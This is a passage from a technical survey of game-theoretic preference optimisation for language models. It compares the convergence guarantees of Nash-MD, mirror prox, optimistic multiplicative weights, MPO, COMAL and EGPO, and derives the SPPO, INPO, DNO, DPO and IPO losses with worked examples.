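P(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

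Solving this gives the update above with η/(1+ητ) as the learning rate. Sokota and colleagues note this equivalence and add a much faster convergence rate. If η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in the game, the divergence from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + ητ in every round. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to preference games. Win rates are at most 1, so L can be set to 1 and η to τ. At τ = 0.1, each round then divides the divergence by 1.01, so reducing it from 5 to 0.01 takes about 625 rounds. Subtracting one half from every win rate leaves the game unchanged but halves L, which reduces the number of rounds to about 160.

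The same update therefore has one guarantee that needs 320,000 rounds and another that needs a few hundred, partly because the learning rates differ and partly because the proofs do. Zhang and colleagues' inequality adds the same allowance for overshooting however close the policy is to equilibrium. But the regularised equilibrium is a fixed point of this update, so the steps and the overshooting shrink as the policy approaches it, and Sokota and colleagues' proof uses this. Nash-MD does need a falling learning rate to converge exactly. With a constant rate, it generally settles slightly off the equilibrium because its opponent is the mixture and not the policy itself.

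### Playing against the next policy

Magnetic mirror descent is slow when the penalty is weak because its learning rate must satisfy η ≤ τ/L². This limit is needed because each step responds to the opponent's current policy, which is about to change. The proximal point method instead responds to the policy that both copies are about to adopt, and with an unlimited learning rate it would reach the equilibrium in one step. But the next policy is then defined in terms of itself, so computing it is as hard as solving the game.

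Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, approximate this with two steps per round. The first is a magnetic mirror descent step against π_t, which gives a provisional policy. The second goes back to π_t and repeats the step, this time against the provisional policy. Both steps penalise distance from μ and from π_t. In the notation used here, the learning rate can be as high as 2 for any τ up to one half, and

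KL(π*, π_T) ≤ (1 + 2τ)^(−T) / (2τ).

At τ = 0.1, this bound reaches 0.01 after 35 rounds, or 70 sets of win rates at two per round. The improvement over magnetic mirror descent grows as the penalty weakens, because progress per round is now proportional to τ rather than τ². The rate again does not depend on the number of responses. Tiapkin and colleagues contrast this with a concurrent two-step method, extragradient preference optimisation, whose published rate worsens as responses are added. They know of no lower bound for this problem, so a faster method may exist.

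A real training run could complete thirty-five rounds, but the theorem requires each one to be exact. Tiapkin and colleagues also analyse approximate steps. If every step gets every response's log-probability right to within ε, apart from a constant shared by all responses, then after enough rounds no rival's margin in the regularised game exceeds 4√ε/τ. To guarantee a margin of at most two percentage points at τ = 0.1, ε can be no larger than 0.00000025. The log-probability of a long response is often below −100, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a number of that size so precisely. No practical run comes close to meeting this condition, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so training may still work with much larger errors.

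### When preferences are nearly transitive

All these rates are for worst-case preferences. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove a rate that improves when the preferences are close to being determined by a score for each response. The margin of A over B is the probability that A is preferred to B, minus one half. If every margin were a difference between scores, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A would sum to zero for any three responses. Koriyama and Liang define D as the distance between the actual margins and the nearest set of margins that meets this condition, and show that D is between one third of the largest such sum and the full sum.

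In this algorithm, the opponent plays its full best reply to the current policy, and the policy then takes a damped step against that reply. With a suitable learning rate, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ²/D² per round. D is at most one half. At that value and τ = 0.1, the factor is 1.04 and the algorithm needs about 160 rounds, the same as magnetic mirror descent. If D is instead 0.1, the divergence halves every round and nine rounds are enough.

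When D is smaller than τ, the damping is unnecessary. Suppose A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 10 and A beats C by 18. The loop sum is 0.02, so D is at most 0.02. At τ = 0.1, each round of undamped replies leaves at most 4% of the distance to equilibrium. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the current policy and the equilibrium assign to any set of responses. After three rounds, less than 0.01% of the distance remains.

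This guarantee would be useful for short training runs if D were small for text, but that seems unlikely. Strong preferences make D large even without cycles, because win rates cannot exceed 100%. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model has A beating C 98.8% of the time. The loop sum is then about 0.31, so D is at least 0.10. D is also a maximum over every response the reference can produce, including gibberish. Undamped replies can also move the policy away from the equilibrium. In the 70% cycle with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, D is 0.2, and each undamped reply near the equilibrium moves the policy about 15% further away. Damping prevents this, but the learning rate that achieves the faster guarantee depends on D, which Koriyama and Liang admit is hard to compute.

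They also prove that one undamped round starting from the reference gives exactly the RLHF solution, with each response's average win rate against the reference as its score. The second round adds a correction for the part of the preferences that scores cannot express. When D is small, later rounds change the policy only by amounts that are negligible compared with D. Two or three rounds could therefore capture most of what the game adds to RLHF if the preferences are close to transitive, though the game adds little in that case.

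### What the penalty costs

An example with two responses shows the bias. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and the reference gives each a probability of one half. A's win rate is 20 percentage points higher than B's against any opponent, so the equilibrium condition sets the odds of A at e^(0.2/τ). At τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium chooses A 88% of the time, while the original game's equilibrium always chooses A. A policy that always chooses A beats the regularised equilibrium 52.4% of the time.

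The reference matters as much as τ. If the reference gives A a probability of 1%, the regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 answers A 7% of the time, and always answering A beats it 68.6% of the time. The table lists this bias and the number of rounds after which each bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01, taking L = 1 for magnetic mirror descent.

| τ | A at equilibrium, reference gives A 50% | A at equilibrium, reference gives A 1% | Nash-MD | Magnetic mirror descent | Mirror prox |
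|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 7% | 80,000 | 625 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 36% | 320,000 | 2,770 | 73 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8,000,000 | 85,000 | 431 |

Strengthening the fixed penalty speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from the original game's. Wang and colleagues object to the penalty for this reason, arguing that the result may not reflect what people prefer. Running more rounds doesn't remove this shift. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent with a fixed uniform magnet in games of hidden information, notes that the policy's weakness against its best opponent never shrinks to zero.

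The equilibrium condition also limits the bias. No rival policy π′ can beat the regularised equilibrium by more than τ KL(π′, μ), because otherwise switching to π′ would be an improvement even after the penalty. A rival close to the reference can therefore win only narrowly. A rival that always gives the same 200-token response has a divergence of 139, so at τ = 0.1 the limit is 13.9. This rules out nothing, since a margin in win probability cannot exceed 1.

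A learned judge is also least reliable on those distant rivals, which is the main argument for the penalty. Munos and colleagues add that the developer may want to stay near a policy already known to be safe. Zhang and colleagues describe the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, in which training exploits the judge's mistakes. Suppose all ordinary responses tie with one another, but the judge wrongly gives some strange text a 90% chance of beating each of them. Under the judge's preferences, the equilibrium of the original game always produces that text. If the reference produces the text once in a million responses, the regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 produces it about 55 times in a million.

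The same arithmetic applies if the judge is right and the strange text is an excellent answer that the reference almost never produces. The formula contains only the reference probability and the judged win rate, so the penalty holds back both kinds of response equally. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on how quickly the judge's errors grow as responses move away from the reference, compared with how much better the best distant responses are. The theorems don't address this because they all take the preference function as given.

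If the judge can be trusted, a developer can make the bias as small as desired by lowering τ. Tiapkin and colleagues calculate how many rounds this takes with a uniform reference over N responses. For a suitably small τ, no rival beats the final policy by more than ε in the original game after about (8 ln N / ε) ln(8 ln N / ε) rounds. With 1,000 responses and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 47,600 rounds of two steps each. The theorem for the average policy guarantees the same margin after 34,500 single-step rounds. The bound for the final policy scales better, however, since halving the margin slightly more than doubles the number of rounds instead of quadrupling it. Wang and colleagues keep τ fixed and change the reference during training.

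## Proofs for the final policy in the original game

Training with a fixed reference brings the final policy to the equilibrium of the regularised game, but that policy can still lose in the original game. Researchers have reduced or removed this bias by moving the reference during training, forecasting the next round's win rates, or taking a trial step before each real one. The fastest convergence rates proved for the original game require assumptions that almost certainly don't hold for text, and the theorem that drops those assumptions gives no rate.

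### Moving the reference

Wang and colleagues move the reference in Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, propose nearly the same algorithm:

1. Take the starting policy as the reference, μ_1.
2. Find the equilibrium of the regularised game with reference μ_n.
3. Make that equilibrium the next reference, μ_{n+1}, and go back to step 2.

Any method that solves a regularised game can carry out step 2, including magnetic mirror descent and Nash-MD.

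In the earlier two-response example, A beats B 70% of the time and the reference gives A a probability of 1%. With τ = 0.1, the first regularised equilibrium multiplies A's odds by e², which raises its probability to only 7%. Each later equilibrium multiplies the odds by e² again, so A's probability rises to 36%, 80%, 97% and then 99.6%.

The method also works for cycles. Each new reference satisfies

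μ_{n+1}(y) ∝ μ_n(y) exp( P(y ≻ μ_{n+1}) / τ ).

This is a multiplicative weights step with learning rate 1/τ, except that the opponent is the next policy and not the current one. For any equilibrium π* of the original game, the algebra behind the earlier proofs now gives

KL(π*, μ_{n+1}) − KL(π*, μ_n) = −KL(μ_{n+1}, μ_n) − ( P(π* ≻ μ_{n+1}) − 1/2 ) / τ.

Neither term on the right can be positive, because a divergence is never negative and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any policy. The policy therefore never moves away from equilibrium, whatever the value of τ. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can change τ during training. In the cycle where each response beats the next 70% of the time, a policy that starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 moves to about 0.447, 0.239 and 0.314 after the first solution with τ = 0.1. Its divergence from equilibrium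 falls from 0.070 to 0.033. Close to the equilibrium, each further solution divides the divergence by about 2.3.

Liu and colleagues prove that the references converge to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. Wang and colleagues also prove convergence in the limit. Neither theorem gives the number of references needed.

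No practical run solves each regularised game exactly. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to approximate solutions. They present this as an advantage over MPO, although Wang and colleagues report a similar extension. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the reference after a fixed number of rounds, because it is hard to tell when a policy has reached the regularised equilibrium.

If the reference moves after every round, the penalty for leaving the reference is the same as the penalty for leaving the current policy, and magnetic mirror descent becomes ordinary multiplicative weights, which spirals outwards. Near the equilibrium of the 70% cycle, with τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the policy takes six rounds to get closer to the equilibrium than the reference it started from, so moving the reference every three rounds would push the reference away from the equilibrium.

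Moving the reference also gives up much of the protection against a faulty judge. In the earlier example, the judge overrated a strange text, but a fixed reference kept its probability to about 55 in a million. Each move of the reference multiplies the text's odds by another 55, so the fourth regularised equilibrium produces it about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could drift too far from its start, and they rely partly on experiments to argue that it doesn't.

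### Forecasting the next win rates

Plain multiplicative weights spirals outwards because each step responds to a policy that is about to change. The optimistic update uses the last round's win rates to guess where the policy is going, and then responds to that guess. Chen and colleagues write it with two policies, π_t and a forecast policy ρ_t:

ρ_t(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ ρ_{t−1}) ),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ ρ_t) ).

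Training starts with ρ_0 = π_1. Both steps begin from π_t, so the forecast is only a provisional move. Each round needs just one new set of win rates, those against ρ_t, because the forecast reuses the previous set. Substituting one line into the other shows that the forecast policies follow

ρ_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) exp( η [ 2P(y ≻ ρ_t) − P(y ≻ ρ_{t−1}) ] ).

Optimistic multiplicative weights adds the most recent change in the win rates to the latest win rates, then applies the usual multiplicative weights update. Popov introduced the gradient version in 1980, according to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026).

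In the table, the 70% cycle starts from probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with η = 1. The probabilities shown are from the optimistic update, and the last two columns give the divergence from equilibrium under each rule.

| Round | A | B | C | Divergence, optimistic | Divergence, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0702 | 0.0702 |
| 1 | 0.508 | 0.283 | 0.209 | 0.0695 | 0.0710 |
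| 2 | 0.513 | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.0687 | 0.0718 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.252 | 0.233 | 0.0680 | 0.0726 |

Both updates move the policy around the equilibrium in the same direction, but the optimistic update also moves it slightly closer. The divergence rises by about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates under plain multiplicative weights, and falls by about the same amount under the optimistic update. The forecast policy is usually a little better than π_t, so responses drawn from π_t win slightly less than half the time against it. This shortfall is about η times the variance. It lowers the divergence by η² times the variance, which outweighs the usual rise of half that size.

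Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that if the learning rate is small and an equilibrium uses every option, the fall in each round is between η²/20 and 5η²/4 times the variance.

Near the equilibrium of the 70% cycle, a lap of the update with the forecast takes about 54 rounds at η = 1 and shortens the distance to the equilibrium by about 31%, whereas a lap of the plain update lengthens it by 44%. After three rounds, though, the two rules' probabilities differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, because the forecast's benefit builds up over whole laps.

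The duality gap can rise while the divergence falls. It rises from 0.08 to about 0.105 over the table's three optimistic rounds, because the policy is in a part of the lap where always answering C does especially well. Chen and colleagues see similar fluctuations in their simulations, so they analyse the divergence.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, apply the same update to language models and call it Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). They prove that the average policy's duality gap is of order 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain multiplicative weights. The forecast errors depend on how far the policy moves between rounds, and a negative term in the regret bound cancels them because its size grows with the same movement.

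The stated bound of 4√D/T, where D is the largest divergence of any policy from the starting one, can't be right when D is large. Suppose A always beats B, but the starting policy gives A a probability of e^−16, so D is 16. At the prescribed learning rate of 1/2, A's log-odds rise by 0.25 per round and are still about −8 after 32 rounds. The average policy almost always answers B, so its gap is close to 1, but the stated bound is 0.5. The usual proof gives 4D/T at that learning rate. For 1,000 responses and a uniform start, this guarantees a gap of 0.02 after about 1,400 rounds instead of 34,500. Against the rival that always gives the same 200-token response, the number of rounds falls from 690,000 to about 28,000.

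Zhang and colleagues argue that ONPO needs no explicit penalty because its updates are stable and keep the policy near its starting point. But limiting the size of each update does not limit how far the policy moves over many updates. At η = 1, the strange text from the faulty-judge example would go from one in a million responses to half of all responses in about 35 rounds.

### A trial step and a corrected step

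Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, compute a fresh set of win rates for the forecast instead of reusing the old ones. They also keep a fixed reference μ. As in mirror prox, each round takes a trial step and then repeats it from π_t against the trial policy:

ρ_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ ρ_t) ).

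The trial step is the mirror descent update for the regularised game. Without the penalty, one round of EGPO from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives the same result as the first optimistic round in the table. The two rules differ from the second round on, when EGPO evaluates two sets of win rates per round and the optimistic update evaluates one.

Zhou and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the final policy's divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks in proportion to (1 − ητ)^T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because the reference policy is fixed, the developer has to choose τ in proportion to ε before training to reach a duality gap of ε in the original game. This takes on the order of 1/ε rounds, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

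Liu and colleagues show that ordinary mirror descent can reach the same gap, but it needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds because its learning rate has to shrink with τ.

EGPO's theorem also allows for random errors in the estimated win rates. If their variance is σ², the policy converges at the same speed, but only to within a divergence of order σ²/(ητ²). Reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 to reduce bias multiplies this term by 100 at the same learning rate. A developer who wants a smaller gap in the original game needs more accurate win-rate estimates as well as more rounds.

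### Linear convergence after a burn-in

The optimistic update needs no reference policy, so its final policy can converge to the equilibrium of the original game without anyone having to choose τ. Wei, Lee and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the game has exactly one equilibrium, the policy's divergence from it eventually falls exponentially (linear convergence). The rate they proved depends on the smallest non-zero probability in that equilibrium.

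Instead of assuming a unique equilibrium, Chen and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. There can then be infinitely many equilibria, but the update approaches the one with the smallest divergence from the starting policy. By the identity used earlier, when every response ties with an equilibrium, each round changes the divergence from that equilibrium by the logarithm of the normalising factor, minus η/2. This change is the same for every equilibrium, so the closest one stays the closest. If the starting policy is uniform, the closest equilibrium is the one with the highest entropy.

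The theorem uses five quantities:

- N is the number of responses.
- L is the largest margin above one half in any comparison.
- ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the update approaches.
- D is the divergence of the starting policy from that equilibrium.
- C measures how strongly win rates react to being away from equilibrium. It is the smallest possible ratio between the largest margin against a policy and that policy's distance from its closest equilibrium.

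If ηL is below one half, linear convergence begins after a burn-in of at most order

D³ (ηL)² N² / ( (1 − 4η²L²) C⁴ ε⁶ )

rounds, unless η is extremely small, in which case the bound has a further factor. After that, the logarithm of the divergence falls by an amount of order η²ε³C² per round.

Most of the proof concerns the burn-in. The policy can approach an equilibrium of a smaller game in which some responses have almost disappeared. One of these responses then wins more than half the time, but it has to grow from a tiny probability. Suppose its probability is e^−50 and its win rate is one percentage point above average. At η = 1, its log-odds rise by 0.01 per round, so it takes about 5,000 rounds to recover. Chen and colleagues' main new step is to show that this recovery always happens and bound how long it takes.

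A single response that loses to all the others violates the assumption, because every response must tie with an equilibrium that uses them all. Possible texts include plenty of gibberish that loses to every sensible answer, so the assumption fails for practically any prompt.

The assumption is fragile even without gibberish. With two responses, it holds only if they tie exactly. With any larger even number, only a numerical coincidence can make all the responses tie with one policy. For an odd number N, suppose the margins were independent random draws from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero. Flipping the sign of all of one response's margins would leave their joint distribution unchanged, so the chance of an equilibrium that uses every response would be 2^(1−N). That is one in four for three responses and about one in a thousand for 11.

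Chen and colleagues justify dropping the uniqueness assumption by saying that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria. The random games just described almost always have only one, which is consistent with Halpern and colleagues' point that multiple equilibria occur only in degenerate cases. But text may well be such a case. If two answers differ only by a comma and people judge them identically, an equilibrium can divide their combined probability between them in any way. Text therefore probably violates Wei and colleagues' assumption too.

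The constants are just as impractical. Since ε is the smallest of N probabilities, it is at most 1/N, so for 1,000 responses ε⁻⁶ is at least 10¹⁸, and N² adds another factor of a million. Only a start extremely close to equilibrium could offset these factors. Chen and colleagues describe their analysis of both phases as loose, so the real burn-in may be far shorter. Their bound is still a vast improvement on that of Wei and colleagues, whose burn-in, by Chen and colleagues' account, grows as N^(4/ε), which is at least 10^12,000 for 1,000 responses.

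### Games that stay slow

The optimistic update converges slowly in some games, no matter how tight the analysis is. In 2024, Cai, Farina and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds T, there is a game with two actions per player in which the update's final duality gap is still above a fixed constant after T rounds. Therefore, no convergence rate can hold for all games of a given size.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain why. If the equilibrium gives some action a very small probability, the policy spends many rounds almost always choosing the same action. The payoffs then have almost no variance under the current policy, so the divergence falls slowly, because its decrease is proportional to that variance. For games with a single equilibrium that uses every action, they prove a linear convergence rate that worsens exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability shrinks. They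 also prove a lower bound with the same exponential dependence.

This lower bound is compatible with the bounds of Chen and colleagues, which worsen only polynomially. It shows that for any number of rounds T, there is a game, which depends on T, where the algorithm makes almost no progress within T rounds. The algorithm can still progress faster afterwards, and Chen and colleagues count the slow early rounds as burn-in.

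The hard games also have two separate players with different actions. A preference game needs more than two responses to behave this way, because with only two, either one wins or they tie. Four are enough. Let A(i, j) be the first player's payoff, between −1 and 1, when that player picks row i and the other picks column j. Let each of the four responses be a pair (i, j) of a row and a column, and let the margin of (i, j) over (i′, j′) be ( A(i, j′) − A(i′, j) ) / 4. These margins form a valid preference game. If the starting policy picks its row and column independently, so do all later policies, and the two choices follow exactly the updates of the two original players at a quarter of the learning rate. The duality gap is half that of the original game. The 2024 result therefore applies to preference games with four responses.

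It concerns only the policy at the end of the run. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in two-action games whose equilibrium uses every action, a run that starts from the uniform policy reaches at least one policy with a duality gap of order √(log T / T) within T rounds. They also show that every policy in such a run can be far from the equilibrium in KL divergence. The gap matters more to a developer because it limits how often the policy can lose. But to identify the policy with the small gap, the developer would have to measure the gap, which requires finding the strongest opponent.

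### Convergence without the assumptions

Orabona proves that the final policy converges even if there are many equilibria and none of them uses every response. The theorem covers any finite game and a wider class of smooth problems. It requires a starting policy that gives every option positive probability and a constant learning rate below 1/(3L). In a preference game no margin exceeds 1/2, so any constant rate below 2/3 works.

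Multiplicative steps can shrink because the policy is approaching an equilibrium, or because it gives almost no probability to a response whose probability should grow again. The proof shows that the policy can't end up in the second situation. Suppose the policy keeps coming back to a point that isn't an equilibrium. Its steps are shrinking, so the responses with positive probability at that point must tie, and some response with probability zero there must be winning. Near that point, the winning response's probability grows by at least a fixed factor every round. Orabona shows that after a late enough visit, the policy would stay nearby for good. The response's probability would then keep growing, which is impossible near a point where it is zero. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found this part of the proof.

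Gibberish and near-duplicate answers no longer cause a problem, so the theorem fits length-limited text better than the results with linear rates do. It guarantees that the policy eventually converges in every fixed game, but it doesn't bound the number of rounds this takes. The 2024 lower bound shows that no single number of rounds is enough for every game.

### Making the average the final policy

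Cai and colleagues take a different route, with a reduction that turns convergence of the average into convergence of the final policy. The learner plays the running average π̄_t in each round and uses the original algorithm only to decide what to add to it. That algorithm needs the win rates against its own policy π_t, which the learner hasn't played. Win rates are linear in the opponent, so it can recover them by subtraction:

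P(y ≻ π_t) = t P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1}).

Applying this to the optimistic update gives a final policy with a gap of order 1/T, without any assumption about the equilibrium. The lower bound doesn't apply because the policies played are no longer those of the optimistic update.

For a neural network, the running average again requires storing every round's model or training a new one to imitate the mixture. The subtraction also multiplies any error in the estimated win rates by about t. A developer can avoid this larger error by sampling from π_t directly, since both players are copies of the same model, but the method then amounts to training as usual and deploying the average.

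### The rates side by side

The table gives the guarantees for exact updates after T rounds and leaves out logarithmic factors. "Exponential" means that the KL divergence from equilibrium eventually falls exponentially.

| Method | Policy | Game | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Average | Original | Gap of order 1/√T | Learning rate suits T |
| Optimistic update (ONPO) | Average | Original | Gap of order 1/T | None on the equilibrium |
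| Optimistic update, Wei and colleagues | Final | Original | Exponential | Only one equilibrium |
| Optimistic update, Chen and colleagues | Final | Original | Exponential after burn-in | An equilibrium uses every response |
| Optimistic update, Orabona | Final | Original | Converges, no rate | None on the equilibrium |
| Moving reference (MPO, COMAL) | Final | Original | Converges, no rate | For COMAL, an equilibrium uses every response the start can produce |
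| Mirror descent, fixed reference | Final | Regularised | Exponential | Learning rate shrinks with τ |
| Mirror descent, small τ | Final | Original | Gap of order 1/√T | τ chosen for the target gap |
| EGPO | Final | Regularised | Exponential | Fixed reference |
| EGPO, small τ | Final | Original | Gap of order 1/T | τ chosen for the target gap |
| Average-to-final reduction | Final, a running average | Original | Gap of order 1/T | Learner can play the mixture |

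Published tables disagree about two of these methods. Chen and colleagues report that MPO reaches a gap of δ in the original game after about 1/δ² rounds, while Zhou and colleagues list its convergence there as asymptotic. The asymptotic entry matches MPO's theorem for a moving reference. The 1/δ² rate matches what mirror descent achieves in a single regularised game with a small τ, as Liu and colleagues note for their own solver.

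The other disagreement is over ONPO, which Chen and colleagues list with a rate of 1/δ for the average policy and no guarantee for the final one, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it, claim linear convergence of the final policy. The difference probably arises because Chen and colleagues cite the February 2025 preprint, which proves only the rate for the average policy and notes that the final policy of plain mirror descent may not converge without a penalty. The version published at NeurIPS later that year adds a linear rate for ONPO's final policy, assuming a single equilibrium and a learning rate of at most 1/8. This result follows directly from Wei and colleagues' theorem. ONPO is the same algorithm as the optimistic update in Chen and colleagues' table, so the guarantee they prove for that update also applies to ONPO whenever an equilibrium uses every response.

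## How the update becomes a training loss, and how that loss differs from DPO

The convergence theorems assume that every round ends with exactly the policy that the update prescribes. A developer can't set a language model's probabilities directly, and has to train the model by gradient steps on a loss instead. Several losses have their minimum at that policy. They differ in how they handle the normalising factor, and most closely resemble the DPO loss. For some, the first gradient step of a round has the same direction as DPO's.

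### The sum over all responses

Multiplicative weights prescribes how much each response's log-probability should change:

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

The left side is the response's log-ratio. A network can compute the log-probability of any text, and a judge can estimate a win rate from a few sampled opponents. But the normalising factor Z_t is impractical to compute exactly because it sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^900 texts of 200 tokens.

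Z_t is also an average over responses from π_t, so a developer could estimate it from samples. This works well when η is small, but at η = 1,000, the value used in the SPPO experiments, the estimate depends almost entirely on the best response in the sample.

### Replacing the factor with a constant

SPPO replaces log Z_t with η/2. For responses y drawn from π_t, it minimises the average of

( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η [ P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] )²,

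so a response that wins half the time should keep its probability, and one that wins more often should gain.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant η/2 with an extreme case. If a fair coin flip sets the preference between each pair of responses to 0 or 1, then with many responses every win rate approaches one half, and log Z_t approaches η/2. They also work out the opposite extreme, a strict ranking in which the better response always wins. Win rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z_t is log((e^η − 1)/η), which is about 0.54η at η = 1 but nearly η at η = 1,000. They chose η/2 partly because intransitive preferences motivated their work, and they suggest tuning the constant as an alternative.

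In the three-response cycle from the hand-worked round, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, replacing log Z_t with a constant makes little difference at η = 1 but a large one at η = 1,000. At η = 1, log Z_t is 0.5008 and the constant is 0.5. At η = 1,000, log Z_t is about 538.4 and the constant is 500.

| Response | Win rate | Exact log-ratio | SPPO's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | −18.4 | +20 |
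| B | 0.44 | −98.4 | −60 |
| C | 0.54 | +1.6 | +40 |

No policy can meet these targets. C starts at 0.2, so its probability can grow at most fivefold, a log-ratio of 1.6. The exact multiplicative weights update at η = 1,000 gives C almost all the probability, but the policy that minimises SPPO's loss gives A about 56% and C about 44%. Even a perfect fit to this loss would therefore be a different and much gentler step.

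Adding the same constant to every target does not change the average gradient at the start of a round. The responses then come from the policy π being trained, and the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero over responses from π because probabilities sum to one. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe the constant as a baseline, a number that policy gradient methods subtract to reduce noise. But SPPO keeps using the same samples while the policy moves away from π_t, and the constant then starts to affect the result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant reduces noise only when it is close to the true value.

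### Subtracting two responses

The other way round the obstacle is to compare two responses to the same prompt. Both have the same Z_t, so it cancels when we subtract one log-ratio from the other:

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) − log( π_{t+1}(y′) / π_t(y′) ) = η [ P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) ].

According to Wu and colleagues, REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) fits the left side to the right side by minimizing the squared error between them. It needs no assumption about log Z_t, but it still needs an estimate of each response's win rate.

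INPO removes that requirement too. Its target is the regularised update, which starts from m_t, the geometric mixture of π_t and the reference policy. The gap between two responses is therefore

h(y, y′) = log( π(y) / m_t(y) ) − log( π(y′) / m_t(y′) ),

and the mixture's own normalising factor cancels as well. Zhang and colleagues draw two responses from π_t, ask the judge which is better, and minimise

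( h(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )²,

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. They prove that this equals the squared loss with true win rates, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on π.

This is because averaging over opponents turns the results of individual comparisons into a win rate. Suppose y wins 60% of its comparisons with responses from π_t. Its target is +η/2 in 60% of them and −η/2 in the other 40%, for an average of 0.1η. This equals η times its win rate minus one half, as the update requires. The argument depends on drawing both responses independently from π_t. A developer who keeps only the best and worst of several samples changes which opponents each response is compared with, so the average no longer equals the win rate against π_t.

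*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same subtraction but measures error differently. DNO applies σ, the function from the Bradley–Terry model, to the difference between two win rates and to the log-ratio gap divided by η. This gives two probabilities, and DNO minimises the cross-entropy between them. The cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities match, which again happens at the exact update.

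Because DNO's targets contain the win rates explicitly, the two responses don't have to come from π_t, so Rosset and colleagues include answers from a stronger model. Their analysis still supports using pairs close to the current policy, since a good fit on responses that the next policy rarely gives doesn't ensure a good fit on the ones it often gives.

### Where DPO's loss comes from

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied this cancellation first, to rewards instead of win rates. The derivation starts from the solution of the KL-penalised reward objective, π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp( r(y)/β ). Solving for the score gives

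r(y) = β log( π(y) / μ(y) ) + β log Z,

where Z is now the normalising factor of the RLHF solution. Every policy is therefore the optimal policy for some scores, and its log-ratios reveal those scores up to a constant. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, so log Z drops out:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( β log( π(y) / μ(y) ) − β log( π(y′) / μ(y′) ) ).

DPO chooses the policy that makes the recorded preferences most likely under this formula. For one labelled pair, the loss is −log σ(a − b), where a is β times the winner's log-ratio and b is β times the loser's. With unlimited data that covers every response, minimising this loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then maximising the penalised reward.

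Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues also proposed in 2023, keeps the pairs but drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It maximises the win rate against a fixed policy ρ, the source of the data, minus τ times the KL divergence from μ. The solution is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ ρ) / τ ).

IPO's optimal policy is one multiplicative weights step from the reference policy μ against the opponent ρ, with learning rate 1/τ. The IPO loss is the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and 1/(2τ), which is INPO's loss with μ in place of the mixture.

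The practical version of DNO uses DPO's loss, −log σ(a − b), with π_t as the reference. Rosset and colleagues consider exact win rates unrealistic to obtain, so they replace DNO's graded targets with a binary label for which response won. This sets the target probability to 1, although win rates differ by at most 1 and the graded target therefore can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73. Multiplying the win rates and 1/η by the same constant moves the targets towards 1 without changing the exact update. To reach 0.99, the rescaled difference has to be about 4.6. A larger constant also increases the amount of data needed, so Rosset and colleagues train only on pairs with a large margin.

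### One labelled pair

Wu and colleagues compare the methods on a single pair with a known winner. They set β = 1/η and start each method from the reference, where a and b are both zero.

| Method | Loss | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(a − b) | Nowhere: it keeps falling as the gap grows |
| IPO | (a − b − 1)² | A gap of 1 |
| SPPO | (a − ½)² + (b + ½)² | a = ½ and b = −½ |

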